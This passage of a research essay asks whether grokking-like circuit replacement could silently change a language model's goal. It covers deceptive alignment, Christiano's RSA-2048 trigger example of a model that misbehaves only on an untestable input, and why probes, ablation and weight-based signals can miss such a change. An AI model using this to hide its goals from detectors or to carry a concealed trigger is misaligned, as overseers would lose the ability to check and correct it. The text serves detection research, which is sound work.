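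Estimates of how likely deception is differ widely. Hubinger put the chance of deceptively aligned language models at about 30% if language modeling is the first route to transformative AI, but asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model would need four properties to become deceptive, starting with goal-directed behavior. This gap suggests that arguments about simplicity cannot yet establish which goal training favors, whereas Varma and colleagues could measure how large the weights had to be for lookup tables.

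### Would the favored goal come later?

If training favors the goal that is also quicker to learn, the network will have that goal from the start and there will be nothing to replace. This may be what happens in CoinRun, where going right is probably both simpler and easier to learn than recognizing a coin and finding a way to it. The analogy with grokking requires a goal that training favors but that is hard to learn.

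Hubinger describes one way a model might acquire a goal late in training. Early on, the model learns proxies such as "go right", which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal. Later it learns enough about the world to represent what training rewards. Training can then build a new circuit that uses this knowledge to choose actions, and Hubinger expects the old proxies to "die out" as the model relies more on the new circuit.

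The events follow the same order as in grokking, but the reason for the change is different. In his account, the new circuit takes over because it performs much better than the proxies, so the model's training behavior would improve. The commenter who questioned the simplicity argument also doubts that a model would accumulate knowledge about the training objective without using it. If the model learns this knowledge because it helps in choosing actions, its goals should improve along with its knowledge, and no sudden change would be needed.

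A hidden change seems more plausible in a model that is already deceptive, because such a model behaves well in training whatever its ultimate goal is. Hubinger points out that improving its training performance therefore no longer changes the goal, and only regularization, such as weight decay, still can. He considers this state stable. But in grokking, weight decay often replaces one circuit with another that needs smaller weights. It might similarly replace a deceptive model's long-term goal without changing how the model behaves in training. Nobody has tested this inference on a deceptive model.

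A late replacement also depends on what Hubinger calls path dependence, the degree to which early events in training determine the final model. If it is high, a goal learned early may stay. The argument from grokking needs it to be fairly low, so that similar training runs end with the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that it is, because the networks eventually arrive at the exact algorithm after a long period in which they seem to learn nothing useful. In 2022, he leaned slightly toward low path dependence, though he noted, as evidence against it, that copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized in completely different ways.

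The experiments with two rules weaken the evidence from grokking. In modular addition, only one natural rule fits the training data, so it is unsurprising that successful networks all learn to add. When two rules fit the data, the rule a network learned depended on its starting weights, the only thing that differed between runs.

To find out when a network's final rule was set, the researchers made small random changes to its weights at various checkpoints and continued training. The final rule became resistant to these changes well before the network's answers outside the training data showed which rule it would learn. One network started moving toward one rule around epoch 600, then reversed direction and learned the other. When the rule is set this early, it is less likely to be replaced late in training, at least while the training data stay the same.

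### What counts as a change of goal?

On one view, a goal is a pattern in what a system does. A thermostat aims for 20 °C if it turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it, so replacing its metal strip with a computer chip that does the same thing doesn't change its goal. Attributing a goal to a model in this sense means predicting what it would do across many situations, including ones that haven't come up. Its internals matter only as a way to make better predictions.

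On the other view, a goal is something inside the system that steers its actions. Hubinger's argument relies on this view, since his deceptive and well-intentioned models take the same actions throughout training but for different reasons. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* argues that researchers should look for some properties anywhere in a model, even without inputs that would trigger them. But a real network may have no distinct part that holds its goal. Hubinger calls his division into knowledge, planning and objective a simplification and expects real models to be messier.

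How much the choice between these views matters depends on where the old and new computations agree.

| Inputs on which the computations agree | Has the goal changed? | Does a detector for the old computation fail? | Could behavior reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | Not if a goal is a pattern of behavior; possibly if it is an internal structure | It can, by reporting that a goal has gone although behavior is the same | No, unless the model trains further |
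| All inputs that anyone tests | It can have, on either view | It can, and no test result contradicts it | Only on an input that nobody has tried |
| Training inputs only | It can have, on either view | It can, but other tests may contradict it | Yes, on suitable new inputs |

Agreement on all possible inputs is a very strong condition. Suppose CoinRun could generate only levels with the coin at the right edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" would agree on every level, but they could still differ if someone edited the picture to move the coin. Two computations agree on all possible inputs only if no such edit makes their outputs differ. Swapping two neurons along with their connections meets this condition.

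A detector that reports a change in this case is wrong if goals are defined by behavior, but it may be detecting a real change if they are defined by structure. The structural difference can matter later, because two networks that give the same answers can still respond differently to the same further training. Mutlu's networks are a limited example, since their answers were similar but not identical. Mutlu froze them after 10,000 shared updates and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. Classifiers for the two training orders differed in accuracy by an average of 0.58 percentage points with 50 labeled examples per digit, but by only 0.09 points with 500. The activations contained nearly the same information about the digits, but it was slightly easier to extract from one network than from the other when there were few examples.

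If the computations agree on all tested inputs but not on every input, the goal may have changed under both views, because the model would act differently in some situation. That situation can be hard to find. In a reply under the talk, Hubinger points out that recognizing a kind of input can be easier than producing one, and refers to an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody is known to have found these primes. A model could behave well unless its input contains them. It could check by multiplying them, but testers could not write the input that triggers the bad behavior. Such a model would pass every test available today, even though its goal, understood as a pattern of behavior, includes what it would do if the primes appeared.

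The structural view is more useful here because a tool that examines the model's internals might detect the second computation even when the trigger is absent. But a probe trained on the tested inputs could still miss the change if it relied on features that both computations share on those inputs.

If the computations agree only on the training inputs, new tests can reveal the difference, as moving the coin does. In the experiments with two rules, networks that had learned neither rule often kept changing their answers to questions outside the training data until late in training, long after their answers to the training questions had stopped changing.

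However, new answers on unfamiliar inputs do not always indicate a new goal. For example, a network that starts getting sums right has become better at addition. CoinRun is better evidence about goals because the agent still runs and jumps competently when the coin has moved, so it is hard to explain its failure to collect the coin as a lack of skill.

The training inputs can also reveal a change if the old and new computations disagree on some of them. When Doshi and colleagues trained networks on data with some wrong labels, removing the memorizing circuit lowered training accuracy.

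### Circuits between the old and the new

Varma and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that grokking is a good model for larger networks. Their explanation requires two separate clusters of circuits, one memorizing and one generalizing, and test performance changes sharply because there are no circuits in between. A realistic model performs well by combining many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

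Adding a third circuit changes the result. Suppose a network has a memorizing circuit, a generalizing circuit and an intermediate one that correctly answers all the training questions and half of the test questions. All circuits that get a given question wrong support the same wrong answer. The three circuits' contributions to the logits always total 10.

| Memorizing circuit | Intermediate circuit | Generalizing circuit | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
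|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

Test accuracy now rises in two steps. With many intermediate circuits, the rise could be almost smooth. If a model's goals changed this way, the model would pass through a series of slightly different goals, with no single moment of replacement. Varma and colleagues add that efficiency is not well defined when the circuits do not fit the training data perfectly. A circuit could then replace another because it gives better answers, and training behavior would change along with the mechanism.

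Even small tasks may have intermediate solutions. The networks that learned neither of the two rules computed a variety of other functions, not just mixtures of the two. Some of these networks had low training loss and low estimated complexity, so they may have found simple solutions that the researchers did not recognize. If two precisely defined rules can have so many alternatives, a language model's goals probably have more.

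The best reply is that a hidden replacement can be gradual. In the table, training accuracy is 100% in every row, and adding more circuits would not change that. A gradual change could be harder to notice, because each checkpoint would behave much like the one before. In grokking, the generalizing circuit grew gradually, and only the test accuracy jumped. Replacement is also possible when the old and new mechanisms share parts. Singh and colleagues saw one strategy replace another in a transformer while most of its second layer stayed the same.

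Under this reply, a replacement is still possible, but there is no longer reason to expect the long stable period followed by a complete takeover that makes grokking such a striking analogy. Without a gap between the clusters, a model might keep a mixture of goals indefinitely. A gradual change also gives testers more chances to see altered behavior, provided that they test inputs on which the goals differ.

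### Replacement in either direction

If two goals fit the training inputs equally well, a preference for small weights favors whichever one smaller weights can implement, whether or not developers intended it. An agent that had learned to seek the coin could therefore come to ignore it if every later training level had the coin at the edge, because the weights used to recognize the coin would no longer improve its score.

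The study of ambiguous rules tested a similar change. Networks were first trained on random samples of one rule until they had learned it fully, then trained only on questions for which that rule and its rival give the same answer. Although none of these questions contradicted the first rule, 7% of the networks partly lost it, while their accuracy on the training questions stayed perfect. When the networks started with the other rule, 8% partly lost it. In both cases, most networks kept the rule they had learned.

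A few of the networks later recovered the full rule. The researchers briefly examined some of these and found that the weights generally differed from the original ones, although many of the same neurons served the same function. A detector trained on the original weights might miss the restored rule, even though the network's answers were the same as at the start.

This experiment comes closest to the imagined case of replacing a goal, because both rules were general and behavior on the training data stayed constant. But the networks only partly lost their original rule, and the researchers do not report that the networks adopted the other one. The loss was easy to see on questions outside the training data, as with ungrokking.

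General abilities can fade in other settings too. *Learning to grok* reports that transformers trained on a set of modular arithmetic tasks could solve new tasks from examples in their input. In deeper models, this ability was temporary, so researchers had to stop training early to preserve it.

Replacement could also improve a model's goals. A collection of proxies might need a separate correction for each situation in which it fails, much as a memorizing circuit needs weights for each new example. With varied enough training, the intended goal could become more efficient to implement than the corrected proxies and replace them. Hubinger agrees that varied training forces a model to understand what its developers want, but he thinks a deceptive model would meet that requirement more easily than one that shares their goal.

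If variety in the training data does favor the intended goal, later training on a narrow dataset could undo the benefit. *Ambiguous out-of-distribution generalization* raises the related concern that a language model's safety training examples may fit both the intended behavior and a harmful alternative, because developers usually do safety training on far less data than pretraining. Ungrokking suggests that a model could also lose an intended goal it had already learned during such training, while still giving the right response to every training example. No experiment has yet tested this in a language model.

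## How could a hidden replacement be noticed?

A model that lost an intended goal in this way would pass any test built from its training examples, and a detector could miss the loss too. But behavioral tests, detectors and ablation fail in different ways, so a developer can learn more by comparing their results than by relying on any one method.

### Four readings at each checkpoint

Suppose a developer has identified a circuit that appears to pursue a goal, trained a detector for that goal, and saved the checkpoint as a reference. At every later checkpoint, the developer measures the model's behavior on training and held-out inputs, the AUC of the frozen detector, the AUC of a detector refitted to the current activations, and how far the model's score falls when the original circuit is ablated. The numbers in this table are invented.

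| Situation | Score on training inputs | Score on held-out inputs | Frozen detector (AUC) | Refitted detector (AUC) | Fall in score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 98% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 40 points |
| The encoding has moved | 98% | 95% | 0.58 | 0.96 | 38 points |
| The information is present but unused | 98% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 point |
| The information is gone or unreadable | 98% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 2 points |
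| Other components have taken over | 98% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2 points |

The scores are the same in every row because the replacement is hidden. If the held-out score had changed, the developer could start by examining the inputs that now get different answers.

When the encoding has moved, the original components still compute the result but write it in a different direction. The developer can switch to the refitted detector. Ablation reliably lowers the score in this case only if it removes components, such as heads or neurons. If the developer instead deletes the detector's old direction, the score may hardly fall even though the circuit is intact, because the circuit no longer writes in that direction.

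If the information is still in the activations but the model no longer uses it, both detectors appear to work normally, which wrongly suggests that the old circuit is still in use. Refitting them can't reveal the change, because the information is still present. Only the ablation shows that the model has stopped depending on the old circuit.

When both detectors fail, the information may be gone, or it may have changed into a form that a linear probe can't detect. A large ablation effect would favor the second explanation, since it would show that the model still depends on the old components. With a fall of only 2 points, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

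If the detector works only after refitting and the old components no longer matter, other components have probably taken over, as happened with the name-mover heads in Pythia. The developer then has to find the new circuit and check whether its steps depend on one another as the old circuit's did.

### Information that a model does not use

Several studies have found information that probes could read but that had little or no influence on the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model chose a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but overwriting the activations there did not change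 the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not prove that a component is unimportant.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, so its accuracy could not identify the one layer where the effect of intervening was concentrated.

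A refitted detector can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Ji and colleagues trained probes to read how deeply nested a bracket was from the activations of Pythia-1B. Before training began, when all weights were still random, a probe explained 86% of the variation in depth. By contrast, the share explained for the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket rose from 3% to 68% during training. A developer should therefore compare a refitted detector with one fitted to an untrained copy of the model.

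A more direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads is to delete that information and see whether the output changes. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits this approach to a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) refines it by splitting activations into many features and ranking them both by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight. A goal detector that relies mostly on the latter kind of feature may keep its accuracy after the goal has changed.

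### When ablation misleads

A small ablation effect can also mean that other components have compensated for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes this in GPT-2 Small on the sentences in which John gives Mary a drink. After the researchers removed the three main name-mover heads, backup heads that normally contribute little began copying the right name. Other heads, which normally lower that name's logit, lowered it less.

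*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B and other models:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit. If a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.4, self-repair is the difference, 0.6. On text from Pythia's training data, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. A developer can guard against self-repair by also reporting direct effects and by removing likely backups together with the circuit.

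Ablation can also mislead if the old and new circuits give the same answer on the chosen inputs. For example, at one point in the simplified network with 113 possible answers, the generalizing circuit contributes 6 to the logits and the memorizing circuit contributes 4. As before, the memorizing circuit supports a wrong answer on test questions.

| Circuit removed | Probability of the right training answer | Probability of the right test answer |
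|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 71% |
| Memorizing | 78% | 78% |
| Generalizing | 33% | 0.6% |

The right answer has the highest logit on training questions in all three cases, so training accuracy stays at 100% whichever circuit the developer removes. The probabilities show that both circuits matter, but only the test questions show that they compute different things. To detect a replaced goal this way, the developer would need inputs on which the old and new goals lead to different actions, and may not know any.

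The opposite error can occur when the old and new mechanisms share parts. Singh and colleagues found that a network used the same second layer for one strategy and then for the strategy that replaced it, so removing that layer would have hurt performance both before and after the switch.

The measured effect of deleting a component also depends on what replaces its output. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs normally, while substituting an average or another input's activations may preserve part of the signal. Ji and colleagues avoided this choice by scaling each component's output up or down slightly and measuring how strongly the predictions responded. Over the 154 checkpoints, changes in this response closely followed changes in the effect of full deletion, with a typical correlation of 0.97. But a small change to a single component can still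 fail to reveal a role that several components share.

### Signals that need no known circuit

All four readings only work if the developer has already identified a goal or circuit. Some researchers have looked, mostly in studies of grokking, for signs of replacement that can be detected without this knowledge.

The simplest candidate signal is a falling weight norm, which accompanied the replacement in modular addition. However, Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained an image classifier that grokked without weight decay while its norm rose. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different signal based on held-out data, found that the norm consistently lagged behind the transition.

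Sparsity, the concentration of a network's weights in a few patterns, has similar problems. Nanda and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all wave frequencies are equally strong in a matrix and close to 1 if a few dominate. It rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to serve as a warning of the new circuit. It also varied widely between networks that had learned the rule. A network trained modulo 109 with weight decay had a coefficient of 0.76 in its embeddings, while networks trained with dropout instead had about 0.2, despite a test accuracy of 99.6%. An alarm set at 0.76 would have missed the dropout networks. The measure also depends partly on the circuit, because using it means assuming that frequencies are the right patterns to count. The same is true of the two measures of frequency concentration used by Zhang and colleagues, which jumped at the same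 time as generalization.

Measures of compression and complexity do not always change early enough to predict a transition. De Mello Koch and Ghosh estimated how much information the hidden layers kept about the input. On the composition of permutations, this quantity began to fall at around 100,000 steps, just as the network started to generalize, so it could help detect the transition but not predict it.

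Truong tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use. It continued to fall for at least 10,000 steps after the networks had generalized, and its value at the transition was three to five times the final one in simple networks. Two runs had similar effective ranks at the transition, 46 and 48, but the first stayed at about 42 and never generalized fully, while the second fell to about 12. Architecture also affected the timing. Adding layer normalization to a transformer cut the share of compression completed by the transition from 87% to 25%.

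Two other signals appear earlier. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) recounts experiments in which the loss surface became far more curved at right angles to the path of training, beginning 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses spectral entropy *H*, which is high when many directions are about equally strong and low when a few dominate. It fits the formula

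remaining steps = *C* · (*H* − *H*\*)^1.65

where *H*\* is the entropy at which networks generalize and *C* is a constant. Each time the gap to *H*\* halves, the predicted remaining time shrinks to about a third. The formula explained 54% of the variation across ten runs, and the paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps. But it counts the warning from the moment the prediction's error first drops below 20%, which nobody can determine until the network has generalized. All the fitted runs also grokked, so the fit shows nothing about false alarms.

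### Reading the weights alone

Prakash and Martin's signals can be computed without training or test data. For each weight matrix *W* with *N* rows, they compute the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, which show how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. They fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues, and its exponent α is supposed to be near 2 in a layer that generalizes well. They also shuffle the entries of *W* at random. Random matrix theory predicts the range of eigenvalues for a shuffled matrix, so eigenvalues far outside that range reveal unusual weights, which Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains that just looking for large weights would be less reliable, because any threshold depends on the network's scale and architecture.

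These measures detected a change that others missed. Prakash and Martin continued training long after their networks had generalized, up to 10 million steps for the image classifier. Test accuracy then collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, and the same happened in a transformer trained on modular addition. Weight norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and a complexity measure had tracked the original grokking but did not identify the collapse. The number of correlation traps rose with the collapse. In the image classifier, the average α was 4.0 before generalization, 2.9 at peak generalization and 1.1 after the collapse.

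The collapse is another case where behavior changes sharply on held-out inputs but stays the same on training inputs, so a developer who stopped monitoring after the first transition would miss it. But nobody has identified the circuits involved. The exponent α is also hard to interpret. Even the best image classifier had an α well above the supposed ideal of 2, and in the modular addition transformer α was so distorted that the researchers had to inspect the eigenvalues by eye.

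### Measuring how tightly training constrains the weights

The local learning coefficient, the complexity estimate used in the experiments with two rules, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with redundant parameters. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. If the loss depends on two weights through *u*² + *v*², then λ is 1. If it depends only on (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and λ is 1/2, where a lower λ means a simpler solution.

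For *n* training examples and an average loss *L*, the theory ranks solutions by

*n* · *L* + λ · log *n*

and prefers the lowest value. With 3,830 training pairs, log *n* is about 8.25. If the generalizing solution's λ is 10 lower, it gains 82.5, and the memorizing solution could make up for this only with a loss that is lower by 0.022 per pair.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found that λ, estimated from training data alone, tracked the onset of generalization in two-layer networks learning modular addition. They stress that the theory determines which solution is preferable, not when training will reach it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also tried to predict the timing, but it analyzed only the 168 runs that grokked, about a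 third of the total.

In a language model, the signal is harder to tie to one circuit. Ji and colleagues' estimates of λ for the 144 components of Pythia-1B ranked them much as ablation did on bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They also measured how sensitive the predictions were to small random changes in each component's weights. Changes in this sensitivity between checkpoints had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's own ablation effect and 0.50 with the median ablation effect of all components, so most of the signal was a trend shared by the whole model. For the eight first-layer heads that can replace one another, the summed sensitivity did not follow the effect of removing all eight together.

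### How often do the alarms go off for nothing?

Few of these studies included runs in which the expected change could not happen, and without such runs an alarm's error rate is unknown. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested several signals on 466 grokking runs under stricter rules, with thresholds fixed in advance and no more than 5% false alarms. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues also weighed false alarms against warning time in a 2026 study.

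A forecaster that combined several of Howe's signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new random seeds, about 60% of the delay before generalization. When Howe changed the training method, the forecaster failed, and so did the weight norm alone, whose median warning fell to zero. A spectral measure that needed no labels initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. It had mainly detected Howe's changes to training, not the coming generalization. On one set of algorithmic tasks, no forecaster met the 5% limit, because networks that could never generalize showed more apparent progress than those that were about to. These results come from one author's preprint, but they give good reason to distrust long warning times in papers that report no false alarms.

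### The hindsight problem

Restricted and excluded loss showed the replacement in modular addition most clearly, but both depend on key frequencies that nobody could have known while it was happening. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could not have predicted when the network would generalize.

Other measures depend on the outcome in less obvious ways. The entropy formula needs *H*\*, which comes from networks that have already grokked. Truong's audit compares each effective rank with its final value, which may be temporary, since the rank in some networks leveled off and later fell again. Li and colleagues present their measures of expert use in OLMoE as a way to monitor generalization without test data, but they focused on samples that the model consistently predicted correctly by the end of pretraining, which nobody could have selected earlier in training.

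A usable warning can rely only on current and earlier checkpoints. One way to get one is to track the old circuit instead of searching for the new one. If the output depends less and less on a known circuit while behavior stays the same, another mechanism must be taking over, even if nobody has identified it. The ablation reading in the four-part check works this way. This method requires understanding the old circuit, and it may give little warning if that circuit stays active until late in the change.

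A developer who doesn't know the circuit could use a fixed set of inputs to measure every component's influence at different checkpoints, and look for any large redistribution. The small scaling changes that Ji and colleagues used would work for this. But heads in Pythia exchanged roles while the algorithm stayed the same, so many redistributions would probably be harmless, and each would need investigation.

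Howe used a precursor that was already known, rather than picking one in hindsight. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the appearance of this earlier head predicted when the ability to copy would emerge, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the prediction rule, without changing it, to networks of a different width and to a different artificial language. The predicted interval was right in 19 of 20 runs.

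The precursor alone was not enough. In another artificial language, attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could never learn to copy. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. Detecting a change of goal in the same way would require a known step that must come before the replacement, and control runs in which the step can occur but the replacement cannot. Nobody has such a precursor for a change of goal.

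### What the checks cost on a large model

| Check | Computation | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | One run of the model per test input | Inputs on which the goals differ |
| Frozen detector | The same runs, plus one weighted sum per reading | Labeled examples to measure its AUC |
| Refitted detector | The same runs, plus training a small classifier | Labeled examples that show the goal |
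| Ablation of a known circuit | One additional run per input | A validated circuit and its likely backups |
| Ablation of every component | One additional run per input and component | Inputs that reveal each component's role |
| Weight norm | One pass through the stored weights | A comparison with normal training |
| Eigenvalues of the weights | One decomposition per matrix | A baseline for random weights |
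| Local learning coefficient | Hundreds of runs per component | Sampling that leaves the predictions intact |
| Forecast from a precursor | Dozens of complete training runs | A known precursor and control runs |

The four readings are practical even for a very large model, since they need only a few runs per test input. Most of the effort is the human work of labeling examples and finding the circuit. Searching for unknown circuits takes much more computation. Ji and colleagues had 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint, and tested 256 nearby weight settings for each component they studied closely. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads and about 13 million pairs of heads, so nobody could test every possible backup. Decomposing a matrix requires no data, but takes about eight times as long when the matrix is twice as wide.

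Control runs are the hardest to scale. Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card, but a company typically trains its largest model only once, so the controls would have to come from smaller models. Howe's grokking results show that a threshold fitted in one setting can fail in another.
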